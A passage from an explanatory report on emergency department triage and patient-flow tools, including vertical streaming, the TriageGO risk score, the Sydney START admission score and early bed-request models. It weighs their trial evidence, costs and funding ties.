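- Someone in the waiting room has untreated pain for two hours, or leaves out an embarrassing symptom because other people can hear.

Returns also include visits unrelated to poor care, such as a planned wound check or a new injury, which make any increase caused by poor care harder to detect.

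The trial's other outcomes fill few of these gaps. The share of patients who gave the top satisfaction rating went from 85.2% to 86.0%, a difference the researchers did not test. The number who left unseen or against medical advice rose from about 26 to 35, which could easily be chance. Hodgson and colleagues do not report deaths, unplanned transfers to intensive care, delays in urgent treatment or incidents in the waiting room. Some of these are too rare to measure without a much larger trial, but reviewing the records of the 679 VPP patients would have been feasible and could have found individual cases of harm.

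The physicians said that moving between the VPP and the main ED interrupted their work but did not meaningfully keep them from sicker patients. They were well placed to notice a serious problem, but they would not necessarily have heard about a patient who got worse after going home.

### What changed in the published version

HealthDay gives 9 July 2026 as the date *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments* appeared in *Management Science*. The published version has the same main result as the manuscript. Its abstract gives an 11-minute (4.2%) reduction, and the matched estimates in the appendix are identical. The manuscript's conclusion gave the improvement as a 4.5% reduction in LOS, but that figure was for the time to the disposition decision. INFORMS removes this ambiguity by listing the two measures separately.

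According to the abstract, the effect is robust to "various confounding factors and potential sources of endogeneity", meaning bias from how patients ended up in one group or the other. The analyses support this only for the factors the researchers measured. The article comes with replication files, which should let others test different adjustments, but not one for a weekly trend, because even the researchers had no dates.

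The manuscript and the published appendix define the decision tree's over-capacity switch differently. The manuscript uses the hospital's definition of major overcapacity, while the appendix sets lower thresholds, with the switch turning on when more than ten patients are waiting for a bed, the median wait exceeds 60 minutes or the ED is over 90% full. A hospital that copied the tree would have to guess which definition to use, and the lower thresholds would send many more patients to the VPP without priority.

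The published appendix also includes an estimate for other hospitals. A department with 40,000 visits a year would save about 6,800 bed-hours, enough to see roughly 2,000 more patients and collect an additional $3 million from insurers and other payers. INFORMS repeats these figures in its press release.

The projected savings are much less certain than the trial's own results. The calculation starts from the unadjusted 11 minutes and allows only reductions between 5 and 20 minutes before adjusting for how well a hospital implements the tree, so it assumes that the tree shortens stays. It also counts every minute of LOS as a minute in a bed, although patients spend part of their stay in the waiting room. With the propensity-score estimate of 6.6 minutes, the same department would save about 4,400 hours of patients' time a year, and only some of those hours would free a bed.

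## TriageGO: individual scores shown to triage nurses in three departments

TriageGO, a commercial tool that began at Johns Hopkins, calculates each patient's risk during triage and recommends a level from 1 to 5 to the nurse. Staff at Mayo Clinic Arizona, by contrast, worked from a short decision tree and never saw a risk score. After three departments in the Yale New Haven Health system adopted TriageGO, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose by almost half. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, and the researchers attribute 15.6 of those minutes to the tool. Nurses also recognised more of the patients who went on to need critical care. However, this was a before-and-after study that compared mostly winter months with mostly summer ones, and it did not follow patients after they left the department.

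### From three probabilities to one level

The nurse collects the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, main complaint and vital signs as usual. The software adds any active medical problems listed in the patient's electronic record. Someone new to the hospital may have no record, and Jeremiah Hinson, one of the tool's developers, told Relias Media that the model's information about the patient's history is then less certain.

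Models trained on each hospital's own past visits then estimate three probabilities, which Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, define as follows:

- **Critical care:** the patient dies in hospital or goes to intensive care.
- **Emergency surgery:** the patient has an operation in an operating room within 12 hours of the disposition decision.
- **Admission:** the hospital admits the patient.

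TriageGO recommends level 1 or 2 when the probability of critical care or surgery is high enough. For everyone else, it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The manufacturer keeps the cut-offs secret. In an invented example, level 2 could require a 5% chance of critical care or a 10% chance of surgery, level 3 a 10% chance of admission, and level 4 a 2% chance of admission.

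| Patient | Critical care | Surgery | Admission | Recommended level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45-year-old with a swollen leg | 0.5% | 0.2% | 8% | 4 |
| 22-year-old with abdominal pain | 0.3% | 6% | 25% | 3 |
| Frail 85-year-old after a minor fall | 1% | 2% | 30% | 3 |
| 20-year-old with a sprained ankle | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5 |

TriageGO does not count resources, so it can recommend level 4 for a patient like the one with the swollen leg, who is level 3 under ESI but will very probably go home. It can also recommend a more urgent level for a frail patient whom the Mayo tree would have sent to a chair. But it does not predict whether a patient needs to lie down, so a department that seats everyone at levels 4 and 5 is using a low risk of admission as a proxy for being able to sit.

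In such a department, the cut-off between levels 3 and 4 is in effect the routing threshold. *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED by Assigning 56% More Patients* (2023), a white paper from the manufacturer Beckman Coulter, charts a "targeted" distribution of patients across the five levels next to the old ESI distribution. A rise in low-acuity assignments is therefore partly a design choice, and judging it requires knowing whether the patients who moved down belonged in the lower-acuity levels.

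The nurse sees the recommended level with a one-sentence explanation, which the software generates from SHAP values, also used by the Mayo researchers. For the patient with the swollen leg, the explanation might include normal vital signs and the lack of other medical problems. It could not include the twelve-hour car trip, which makes a blood clot more likely, because the model has no input for it. The nurse knows about the trip, which is a good reason to leave the final decision with the nurse.

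Most hospitals let nurses change the tool's recommendation by only one level. This limit could matter for a patient with a tear in the aorta, a condition that nurses sometimes place at level 3. If the tool recommended level 4, a nurse who suspected a tear could not assign a level more urgent than 3 unless the hospital allowed an exception.

### From HopScore to a commercial product

The tool began as a research project called HopScore, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) supported with a $300,000 grant from 2015 to 2018. *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients* (2018) tested a random forest on the records of 172,726 past visits to an urban and a community department. The AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, and the model identified patients with bad outcomes at least as well as the nurses' ESI levels did.

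The researchers set the model to assign the same share of patients to each level as the nurses had, so it could not do better simply by calling more people urgent. It moved 14,326 patients whom nurses had placed at level 3 to a higher level. Of these, 6.2% needed critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% at level 3, and hospitals admitted 45.4%, compared with 18.9%. This is good evidence for moving some patients up, but not for moving others down, which the time savings from seated care depend on.

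Hinson and Levin (2023), in *Data-Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage*, report that the tool moved more Johns Hopkins patients to triage levels 4 and 5 without added risk or longer stays for that group. AHRQ's project summary, *HopScore*, reports that patients saw a clinician 10 minutes sooner and the decision to admit came 58 minutes sooner, but the time from arrival to discharge did not change.

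### What changed at Yale New Haven

The main study is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025). It covers 174,648 visits to three departments in the 180 days before and the 180 days after each one adopted the tool. The table uses the study's visit counts as reported by Levin and colleagues. The row for levels 1 and 2 is the total minus the other levels.

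| Triage level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All | 83,404 | 91,244 |

If the share of patients at each level had stayed the same, about 21,800 of the later patients would have been at level 4 or 5. The actual number was about 10,500 higher, or 58 more patients a day across the three departments. About four-fifths of this net increase came from level 3 and the rest from levels 1 and 2.

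Departments commonly send patients at these levels to fast track or a vertical area, so many more patients became eligible for treatment in a chair. But these figures count only the triage levels assigned, and Levin and colleagues do not report how many of the patients received vertical care.

The mix of patients at each level also changed. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article on the study, reports that more older patients went to the high-acuity levels and more younger ones to the low-acuity levels. This shift is in the right direction, since Nguyen found that ESI levels understate the risk of the oldest patients. Chest pain became more common among low-acuity patients. Many people with chest pain are not seriously ill, but a department needs to do an electrocardiogram before sending them to the waiting room.

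### How much of the time saved is due to the tool

Median length of stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other differences between the periods, Taylor and colleagues attributed a reduction of 15.6 minutes, or 5%, to the tool. This is more than the 10.75-minute drop at Mayo, but Mayo's figure is a mean, so the two are not strictly comparable.

The longest stays shortened the most, which is odd if the main cause was sending more low-acuity patients to faster areas. The table covers only the visits in the economic evaluation, which excluded patients who left before a disposition decision.

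| Point in the distribution of LOS | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of visits are shorter | 182 minutes | 173 minutes | 9 less |
| Half are shorter (the median) | 311 minutes | 292 minutes | 19 less |
| Three-quarters are shorter | 554 minutes | 496 minutes | 58 less |

Patients with minor problems seldom stay for nine hours, but boarders often do. More available inpatient beds would produce this pattern without any change in triage. Faster recognition of very ill patients might also produce it, and the news article reports that the most urgent patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner. These figures are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

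The number of visits also rose by almost a tenth. If all the additional patients had minor problems and left quickly, the median would have fallen by roughly 25 minutes even if nobody was treated faster. That is an extreme assumption, and the adjustment should remove some of this effect. But severity on arrival is usually measured by triage level, and the tool changed how nurses assign it.

The three departments adopted the tool at different times between 19 May 2021 and 4 April 2023. A staggered rollout usually strengthens a study, because a single outside event is unlikely to coincide with every start date. Researchers can also compare departments that have the tool with those still waiting for it, which is a stronger design than comparing each department with its own past.

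However, staggering the start dates does not remove seasonal effects if the dates fall at similar times of year. A department that started on 19 May had an earlier period from late November to mid-May and a later one from mid-May to mid-November. For one that started on 4 April, the earlier period began in October. So at both ends of the rollout, the researchers compared colder months with warmer ones, when respiratory infections put less pressure on beds. The first department's earlier period also included the pandemic winter of 2020–21. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal trends could have affected their results.

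### Fewer missed critical patients, but not fewer missed operations

Among patients who went on to need critical care, nurses triaged 78.8% as high-acuity before the tool was introduced and 83.1% afterwards. The number missed at triage fell from 212 to 169 per 1,000 such patients.

This is the most persuasive result in the study. The share of patients at levels 1 and 2 fell from 27.3% to 24.9%, so nurses were choosing more accurately and not just recognising more of the critical patients by assigning level 2 more freely. The season could still have played a part, because the illnesses that send people to intensive care in winter may be easier or harder to spot than those in summer.

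Recognition of patients who needed emergency surgery did not improve, going from 41.2% to 39.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. If 1% of patients needed such surgery, the standard error of the difference would be more than two percentage points. The low level matters more than the change, because about three in five of these patients did not get a high-acuity level in either period. The 22-year-old with abdominal pain shows why. A patient with appendicitis can have normal vital signs and no medical history, which leaves the model little information beyond the complaint. Many such operations can safely wait a few hours, but someone should check on these patients while they wait.

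Hospitals admitted fewer than 4% of low-acuity patients in both periods, which is the main safety result for this group. If the extra 10,500 low-acuity patients had been a random selection of level 3 patients, admitted at the 2011 national rate of 15.5%, the group's overall rate could have risen to nearly 8%. It stayed below 4%, so the nurses and the tool together were fairly good at finding patients who would go home.

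A constant rate in a larger group still means more patients, however:

- Before: 4% of 19,934 is about 800 admitted patients.
- After: 4% of 32,300 is about 1,290.

These figures are upper limits, because the rates were below 4%. Part of the increase of up to about 490 patients reflects the larger number of visits. If the share of patients at each triage level had not changed, the later upper limit would have been about 870, so the change in triage accounts for up to 420 more patients in six months, or between two and three a day. The tool put these patients, who would have needed admission anyway, in a group that staff treat as likely to go home, often in an area with less monitoring.

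Starting in a chair does little harm to a patient who needs a night of antibiotics for an infected hand, but it could seriously harm one with early sepsis. The number of low-acuity patients who died or went to intensive care would therefore be a better measure of harm than the number admitted.

The triage level may also influence the admission rate. Relias Media mentions studies suggesting that an overly urgent level biases staff who see the patient later and may lead to unnecessary admissions. A lower level could reduce admissions, either by avoiding one the patient did not need or by making a physician less likely to look for a serious illness.

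Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health* (2025), a notice for a promotional webinar, advertises the "safe reclassification of 18.7% of mid-acuity patients". The 18.7% is the relative fall in level 3's share of visits, from 48.8% to 39.7%. Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left the department, so the study can't show how many of those sent home had a missed illness, and its data are too limited to support the word "safe".

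### Nurses who agreed with the tool

At Johns Hopkins, nurses' own ESI levels matched the tool's recommendations for 80% of patients, according to AHRQ. Taylor and colleagues found that nurses who agreed with the tool more often generally identified high-risk patients better than the tool would have alone, while nurses who agreed less often did worse than the tool in every comparison.

A nurse who accepted every recommendation would perform exactly as well as the tool. If nurses who often agreed with the tool did better than it on similar patients, the gain must have come from the cases in which they overrode it, and pressing them to agree every time would remove that gain. Nurses who agreed less often seem to have made more changes for the worse than for the better.

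Taylor and colleagues, quoted in *What if AI ran ER triage?*, suggest that the nurses with high agreement may have had better clinical judgement to begin with. A skilled nurse and an accurate model will often agree even if the nurse hasn't seen the model's recommendation. To measure how much the recommendation itself helps, researchers would need to hide it from randomly chosen nurses or for randomly chosen patients.

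Consistency between nurses is also weak evidence of accuracy. The white paper reports agreement of 70% to 85% between nurses using the tool, compared with less than 60% for ESI in a separate multinational study. Nurses who have all seen the same recommendation would probably agree more, even if it was wrong. The outcomes of patients whose recommendations were overridden would be more useful evidence, and hospitals can track them as part of routine monitoring. The software already lets nurses enter their reasons for disagreeing.

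### Who developed and paid for it

Many of the people who evaluated TriageGO also stand to gain from its sales. Scott Levin, who helped develop it, founded StoCastic in 2017 to sell it, and Hinson was StoCastic's chief medical officer, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022). Beckman Coulter, part of the Danaher group, bought StoCastic in 2022. Radiometer, another Danaher company, now markets the tool, which is available only in the United States according to Radiometer's *Study finds that new AI-enabled tool, TriageGO, is associated with improved triage* (2025).

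*Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same rollout, lists three of its seven authors as affiliated with Beckman Coulter. Danaher funded the economic evaluation and employs Levin and Hinson, who both worked on it and are entitled to royalties on the technology. Hinson also co-authored the *NEJM AI* study. Taylor, who led that study and is the evaluation's senior author, reports research funding from Beckman Coulter.

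The evaluation discloses these interests in detail, and they don't make the visit counts wrong, since the counts come from hospital records. The risk of bias is greater where the researchers had to use judgement, such as in deciding how to adjust for the season or how many additional visits to attribute to the tool. Outsiders can't easily check the tool because the cut-offs are secret and other researchers can obtain the patient data only through Yale. An evaluation by a group with no stake in the product would be more informative than another by its developers.

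### Why one rollout is worth $12.6 million or $0.9 million

Levin and colleagues estimated from 170,723 of the visits that revenue over 180 days rose by $15.4 million. The effect on operating margin, which is revenue minus cost, depends almost entirely on how one estimates the cost of an additional visit.

| | Before | After, "hospital management" method | After, "public policy" method |
|---|---|---|---|
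| Revenue | 138.3 | 153.7 | 153.7 |
| Cost | 130.3 | 133.2 | 144.8 |
| Operating margin | 8.0 | 20.6 | 8.9 |

The hospital management method treats 70% of costs as fixed, because the hospital needs the building and most of the staff however many patients arrive. Another 20%, for supplies and drugs, rises with the number of visits. The last 10% is labour that managers can adjust, such as overtime and contract nurses, and varies with total hours of care. Visits rose by 9.6%, which added about $2.5 million in supplies and drugs. Total hours of care rose by about 3%, which added $0.4 million in adjustable labour. The 7,795 additional visits therefore cost about $370 each, while the average visit brought in about $1,700.

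The public policy method charges each additional visit the full average cost, about $1,600, including a share of the building and of nurses who would have been on shift anyway. That leaves about $100 per visit. (The published figure actually keeps cost at a constant share of revenue. Holding the cost per visit constant, as the paper describes, would give a margin gain of about $3.0 million instead of $0.9 million.)

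The first method uses marginal cost and the second uses average cost. The first is more accurate for a hospital deciding what to do this year. It becomes less accurate over several years, because a department that keeps adding patients eventually needs more rooms and nurses. An insurer or government would need a different calculation, since the hospital's additional $15.4 million is money that somebody else paid.

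A bigger problem is that the $12.6 million gain credits the tool with all 7,795 additional visits. A 5% shorter stay makes room for only about 5% more patients, or a little over half of those visits. With a 5% increase in visits, the same method gives a gain of about $5.6 million.

Even that estimate assumes the additional patients came because there was room for them. A triage tool acts only on people who have already arrived, and arrivals rose by 9.4%. The tool could add visits by keeping people from giving up and leaving, but the share who left before disposition barely changed, from 2.3% to 2.2%. At the earlier rate, about 140 more people would have left. Counting only those visits, the gain would be about $190,000. This is probably too low, because more people might have left without the tool as the departments got busier, and shorter waits may reduce the number of ambulances sent elsewhere.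 Still, much of the $12.6 million depends on demand that was rising anyway.

The costs are also estimates. Levin and colleagues measured revenue but calculated the earlier costs by assuming an operating margin of 5.8%, adapted from a 2014 national analysis. The manufacturer's white paper had put the savings at Johns Hopkins at $450,000 a year for 60,000 visits, or $7.50 per visit. The $12.6 million is about $141 per visit.

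The break-even prices are more useful than the total to a hospital considering buying such a tool, because they are the most it could pay per visit without losing money if stays became 5% shorter.

| Department | Hospital management method | Public policy method |
|---|---|---|
| Full, with more patients waiting to come | $66.02 | $4.69 |
| Able to meet demand already | $8.00 | Nothing |

The $8.00 saving comes entirely from overtime and contract labour, so a hospital gets it only if managers cut those hours when stays get shorter.

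## The Sydney admission-risk score and early planning for beds

The Sydney Triage to Admission Risk Tool (START) estimates at triage how likely a patient is to need admission, so that staff can start looking for an inpatient bed while the patient is still having tests. TriageGO uses a similar probability to choose the triage level. START is a simpler statistical score, built without machine learning, that a nurse can add up on paper. It is a useful comparison because researchers have tested whether it gets patients through the department faster. In a small pilot, stays were two hours shorter with the score. In a later trial that randomised days, clinicians made admission decisions earlier, but any reduction in length of stay could easily have been due to chance.

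### How points become a probability

Dinh, Berendsen Russell and colleagues (2016), in *The Sydney Triage to Admission Risk Tool (START) to predict Emergency Department*, used the records of 1.72 million adult visits to 23 large hospitals in New South Wales. They fitted a logistic regression and turned its weights into whole points:

- **Triage category:** 24 points for category 1 (the most urgent), 16 for 2, 11 for 3, 5 for 4 and none for 5
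- **Age:** 9 points at 80 and over, 6 at 60 to 79, 3 at 40 to 59 and 1 at 20 to 39
- **Arrival by ambulance:** 4 points
- **Hospital admission in the past 30 days:** 3 points
- **Arrival between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m.:** 1 point
- **Main complaint:** from 6 points off for an eye, ear, nose or throat problem to 5 points on for "other medical"

The triage category comes from the Australasian Triage Scale, which sets how soon staff should see a patient (within 10 minutes for category 2 and 30 minutes for category 3). Each point multiplies the odds of admission by about 1.2. The table shows the points for five invented patients who arrive in the afternoon.

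| Patient | Points | Total | Average predicted probability in that score band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old with a sprained ankle, category 4 | 1 + 5 − 4 + 1 | 3 | 14% |
| 45-year-old with a swollen leg, category 3 | 3 + 11 − 3 + 1 | 12 | 47% |
| 22-year-old with abdominal pain, category 3 | 1 + 11 + 2 + 1 | 15 | 47% |
| 85-year-old after a minor fall, by ambulance, category 4 | 9 + 5 + 4 − 4 + 1 | 15 | 47% |
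| 70-year-old with chest pain, by ambulance, category 2 | 6 + 16 + 4 − 3 + 1 | 24 | 81% |

The band from 11 to 20 points is wide, and the patient with the swollen leg is near the bottom of it, so 47% is too high for that patient. The probabilities are also high because Dinh and colleagues counted stays in short-stay units and transfers to other hospitals as admissions. Hospitals admitted 41% of all patients by that definition.

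The score's AUC was 0.82. A formal test showed imperfect calibration, but with this many visits the test would detect even trivial errors, and Dinh and colleagues judged the errors too small to matter clinically.

### The pilot: two hours shorter

The pilot took place at a Sydney hospital with about 80,000 emergency visits a year, on Mondays and Tuesdays between September and November 2018. Ebker-White, Bein and colleagues, in *The Sydney triage to admission risk tool (START) to improve patient flow*, describe the steps:

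1. An investigator calculated the score while the nurse carried out triage as usual.
2. If the score was above 16, the investigator alerted the consultant (senior physician) in charge of the ED.
3. The consultant briefly assessed the patient, then decided whether the patient would need admission and under which specialty.
4. A senior nurse asked the hospital's bed managers to find a bed while the ED team continued with tests and treatment.

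The score flagged 155 patients, and the hospital admitted 139 of them (90%). Consultants completed the early assessment for 113. Most of the others did not receive it because no consultant was free, and in 12 cases the consultant disagreed with the score. The 113 patients had a median length of stay of 301 minutes, compared with 423 for matched controls. Of the 113, 39.8% left the ED within four hours, an Australian performance target, compared with 21.2% of the controls.

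Some of this difference probably comes from how the researchers formed the groups. Each control had a similar score and went to the same specialty on the same day, but no consultant had agreed early on that the control needed admission. The START group therefore contained the more obvious cases, while some controls may have needed hours of tests before anyone could decide. Adding back the 42 flagged patients without a completed assessment raised the median to only 308 minutes. This check is weak because about 12 of the 42 went home, whereas all the controls were admitted.

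The two groups also competed for the same beds. If a bed manager gave the next free bed to a flagged patient, a control patient may have waited longer, which would widen the gap between the groups without saving any time overall. Ebker-White and colleagues note that the control patients' stays were typical for the hospital, so this is unlikely to explain most of the two-hour gap.

### The trial in two departments

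*Applying Sydney Triage to Admission Risk Tool (START) to improve patient flow* (Berendsen Russell, Seimon and colleagues, 2024) reports a stronger test, run in two other Sydney departments between July and September 2021. The researchers randomised which days would be START days. Research nurses calculated the score for every patient they observed, but told the senior clinician the result only on START days. Both departments already used early assessment by senior staff, so the comparison measures the effect of adding the score to that assessment.

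| | Pilot, START | Pilot, control | Trial, START | Trial, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 113 | 113 | 355 | 418 |
| Median time to admission decision, minutes | 32 | 164 | 136 | 182 |
| Median LOS, all patients, minutes | 301 | 423 | 351 | 383 |
| Median LOS, admitted patients, minutes | 301 | 423 | 441 | 470 |
| Left within four hours | 39.8% | 21.2% | 30.1% | 28.2% |

The median stay was 32 minutes shorter on START days, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.85 in the abstract and 0.62 in the results table). The median also exaggerates the shift, because stays were only 8 minutes shorter at the 25th percentile (221 minutes on START days versus 229 on control days) and 15 minutes shorter at the 75th (565 versus 580).

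The result for the four-hour target is no clearer (p = 0.62). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4.5 percentage points worse with START to 8.3 points better. This interval is too narrow because, as in the Mayo field test, visits on the same day are related, and the trial covered at most about 50 days of observation across the two sites.

The researchers nevertheless conclude in the abstract that START was associated with "some reduced ED length of stay". A real reduction of 32 minutes would matter to a busy department, as they argue, but their conclusion in the full paper is more accurate because it describes the reduction as not significant. The trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit, though. The researchers had planned for 1,200 patients at three sites, but the pandemic limited them to 773 at two and changed how both hospitals admitted patients.

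The clearest result was that clinicians decided to admit patients 46 minutes sooner (p < 0.001). However, this outcome is close to the intervention itself, because START prompted staff to decide early and they recorded the decision by setting an "admission ready" icon on the tracking system. Subtracting the medians suggests that admitted patients waited roughly 305 minutes after the decision on START days and 288 on control days. Part of the time saved before the decision was apparently offset by a longer wait for a bed.

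The safety data are limited. The hospitals admitted about 61% of patients on both kinds of day, so there is no sign that an early flag led staff to admit people who could have gone home. In the pilot, inpatient teams reported no adverse events, but 9% of assessed patients changed specialty before reaching a ward. Neither study reported deaths or readmissions.

A much larger trial is under way. Curtis, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergency nurse Protocols Initiating Care—Sydney Triage to Admission Risk Tool*, planned to introduce START at 30 sites across four health districts, which switch over in random order. They hypothesised that stays would be an hour shorter. The sites also adopt an alert for deteriorating patients and protocols that let nurses start treatment, so even a clear improvement would not show how much START contributed.

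The trial was in its evaluation phase in September 2025, according to the University of Sydney's *EPIC-START newsletter* (2025). By then, staff at the research sites could sort patients on a screen by likelihood of admission. NSW Health's *Emergency Department Taskforce newsletter* (2026) calls early results promising and reports that START predicts admissions with about 80% accuracy, but it gives no figure for time saved. START AI, a version that will use more clinical information, is in development.

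### When a prediction justifies a bed request

START's threshold of 16 points doesn't depend on how crowded the ED is or how much trouble a false alarm causes. Chen, Argon and colleagues (2022), in *Using Hospital Admission Predictions at Triage for Improving Patient Length of Stay*, derived a rule that accounts for both. They used 2012 data from an academic hospital in the south-eastern United States, where boarding lasted almost four hours on average.

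Staff normally finish the work-up, decide to admit the patient and only then request an inpatient bed. If the work-up takes three hours and preparing the bed takes two, the patient spends five hours in an ED bed. If staff request the inpatient bed at triage, the two tasks overlap and the patient leaves after three hours. The time saved equals the length of the shorter task, here two hours.

Chen and colleagues compared the expected cost of requesting a bed at triage with that of waiting for the decision. An early request is worthwhile when:

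z ≥ c1 / (c2 + w × T)

Here z is the predicted probability of admission, T is the expected time saved if the patient is admitted, and w is the cost of each hour a patient spends in the ED. A request costs c1 at triage and c2 after the decision. Chen and colleagues saw no reason for the two to differ and set both to 1.

Nobody knows what w should be, so the researchers asked how many correct early requests would make up for one false one. An emergency physician on the team considered ten reasonable. Ten correct requests save 10 × T hours, so 10 × w × T = 1. That makes w × T equal to 0.1 and the threshold 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 91%. If two correct requests were enough, the threshold would be 67%. The threshold therefore depends mostly on a judgement about how many false requests the hospital will tolerate.

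Crowding lowers the threshold because a bed that empties sooner also helps the patients waiting for it. In a simplified version with no new arrivals, the saving is multiplied by the number of patients waiting for the bed plus the one in it. With three patients in total, the threshold drops from 91% to 77%.

A false request wastes the time of the staff who arranged the bed. *Improving Patient Flow through Early Bed Requests at UNC Hospital ED* (Riederer, 2016) points out that it can also affect other inpatients, because preparing a bed may mean prioritising someone else's discharge. Chen and colleagues worry more about losing the trust of ward staff, who may stop acting on early requests if they often prepare for patients who never come, and correct requests will then bring no benefit.

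### Simulated gains from early requests

Chen and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation of the same ED, considering only patients at triage levels 1 and 2. With one false request a day, mean length of stay fell by about 5 minutes from a baseline of 356. With three a day, it fell by almost 10 minutes, which they equate to room for about five more patients a day. Requesting a bed for every patient would have cut the mean to 318 minutes but produced 66 false requests a day. That 38-minute reduction is roughly the most that earlier requests could achieve in this department.

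The simulated gains were larger during a six-week surge in arrivals. With 400 inpatient beds, mean length of stay fell from 543 minutes to about 500 with one false request a day and to less than 460 with three. But the hospital normally had only 310 to 350 beds, and Chen and colleagues note that the policies would have made no difference in the surge without the extra beds.

A hospital can also request beds for the department as a whole. Suppose ten patients each have a 30% chance of admission. None comes near a 91% threshold, but there is an 85% chance that at least two will need a bed. Cheng, Argon and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions*, simulated a system that adds up these probabilities at regular intervals, such as every hour, and requests beds without naming patients. In the simulations, it reduced boarding by 30% to 70% and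 mean length of stay by 6% to 15%, while prepared beds stood empty for only modest periods.

Pooling works only if most admitted patients can use any of the requested beds. General medicine wards come closest to this, but they took only 16% of ED admissions at one academic hospital in the researchers' partner system, compared with 70% at a large non-academic one. Cheng and colleagues found that the benefits remained even when only some beds were eligible for early requests.

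All these gains come from simulations. Chen and colleagues considered a live test of their policies too disruptive. They mention a feasibility pilot in the same ED but report no results from it.

### Why an accurate prediction may save no time

An early bed request helps only if the hospital can act on it. Suppose staff finish a patient's work-up at 4 p.m. and the hospital needs two hours to prepare a bed. If a bed is free all day, a request at 1 p.m. lets the patient leave the ED at 4 p.m. instead of 6 p.m. But if the hospital is full and the next inpatient goes home at 5 p.m., the ED patient leaves at 7 p.m. whether staff request the bed at 1 p.m. or 4 p.m. A perfect prediction would not change this. The early request could move the patient ahead of someone else in the queue, but then the other person waits longer.

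Chen and colleagues' policy stops making early bed requests when inpatient beds run short, which is when boarding is likely to be at its worst. False requests at those times could fill the queue and delay patients who need admission. Early notice can still help a full hospital if the ward responds by discharging someone sooner.

Before adopting a score, a hospital could split its boarding time into the wait for a bed to become free and the time to prepare it. Early requests mainly shorten the preparation time. Chen and colleagues estimated that an early request would save about two hours, but they could not separate the two parts and assumed that preparing a bed would take as long as boarding does now. This probably overstates the saving in a hospital that is often full.

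The availability of senior staff can be the constraint too. In the pilot, 30 of the 155 flagged patients missed the early assessment because the consultant was busy. A more accurate score would not have freed the consultant, and flagging more patients would have taken more of the consultant's time. Every early assessment also takes a senior physician away from other patients, and neither Sydney study measured the effect on them.

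A rural hospital in the American Midwest used START without the senior assessment. Under the protocol in *Using START to Reduce ED-2* (Sackmann and Callies, 2025), nurses in its 12-bed ED were to score every adult and call the bed manager when the total reached 17. Over three months, the mean time from the admission decision to departure went from 56.7 to 55.7 minutes (p = 0.70).

The score's accuracy was part of the problem. The hospital admitted only 46% of the patients who scored 17 or more (207 of 449), about half the rate in the Sydney pilot. The score still identified 85% of admissions, close to the 87% in the Sydney trial. But this ED admitted only about one patient in eight, so a much larger share of its high scores were false positives.

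Better predictions alone would probably not have fixed the process. Nurses completed the score for only about 36% of eligible patients, and some forgot it when the department was busy. In a survey, staff said colleagues in the ED and on the wards still waited for the admission order before requesting or assigning a bed. When a ward needed its on-call nurse to take another patient, the hospital waited for a physician to order the admission before calling the nurse in, because it could not justify the expense on a prediction alone.

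## Randomised trials in Maastricht and Istanbul

The Mayo Clinic and TriageGO studies compared one period with another. Researchers in Maastricht and Istanbul instead set out to randomly assign patients treated over the same weeks to care with or without a score. In Maastricht, the score predicted deaths better than physicians did but changed the treatment plan of only one patient in 644. The Istanbul study reports far fewer deaths and complications with an AI triage system, but it describes the randomisation in contradictory ways and some of its figures are inconsistent with each other. The best randomised evidence that a score can improve a choice between waiting patients comes from ambulance dispatch in Sweden.

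### What random assignment adds

Fewer patients arrived at Mayo Clinic Arizona during the trial than before it, and it is unclear exactly how much of the shorter stay was due to this. Random assignment avoids this problem because both kinds of care run at the same time, so a quiet week or a faster laboratory affects both groups. It also balances, on average, unrecorded factors such as frailty, which a regression can't adjust for. Some imbalance remains by chance, but a confidence interval accounts for it.

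However, patients who are randomised individually can still affect one another. Suppose ten patients arrive together, one physician sees each for ten minutes, and a score moves five randomly chosen patients to the front. Those five wait an average of 20 minutes and the others wait 70, so the trial shows a 50-minute benefit. If the department then used the score for everyone, the average wait would be 45 minutes, the same as without the score, because the physician works no faster. The five patients waited less in the trial only because the control patients waited longer.

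Comparing the two groups can also understate the benefit. If a score sends a patient to a chair, the next person in line gets the bed, and that person may be in the control group. Both groups then wait less, but the comparison misses the control group's share of the improvement. This matters a great deal for vertical care, which is meant to help mainly by freeing beds for other patients.

Statisticians call this interference. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, used queueing theory to study it in programmes where a limited number of staff respond to patients, such as those who stop taking their tuberculosis medication. Past a certain point, enrolling more patients without adding staff makes everyone wait longer, which shrinks the measured effect and can make a larger trial less likely to detect a benefit. Risk scores can have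 the same problem, as in the Sydney pilot, where consultants were too busy to assess some of the flagged patients. Boutilier and colleagues therefore want trials to report how quickly patients received the service.

Researchers can reduce interference by randomising larger units. The later Sydney trial randomised days, so patients in the department on the same day mostly received the same kind of care. Other trials randomise whole hospitals. In a stepped-wedge trial, such as the 30-site trial of the Sydney score, every site starts with usual care and switches to the intervention at a randomly chosen time. Repeated measurements at each site let researchers adjust for trends, as the protocol *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* explains. Randomising days or hospitals reduces statistical precision.

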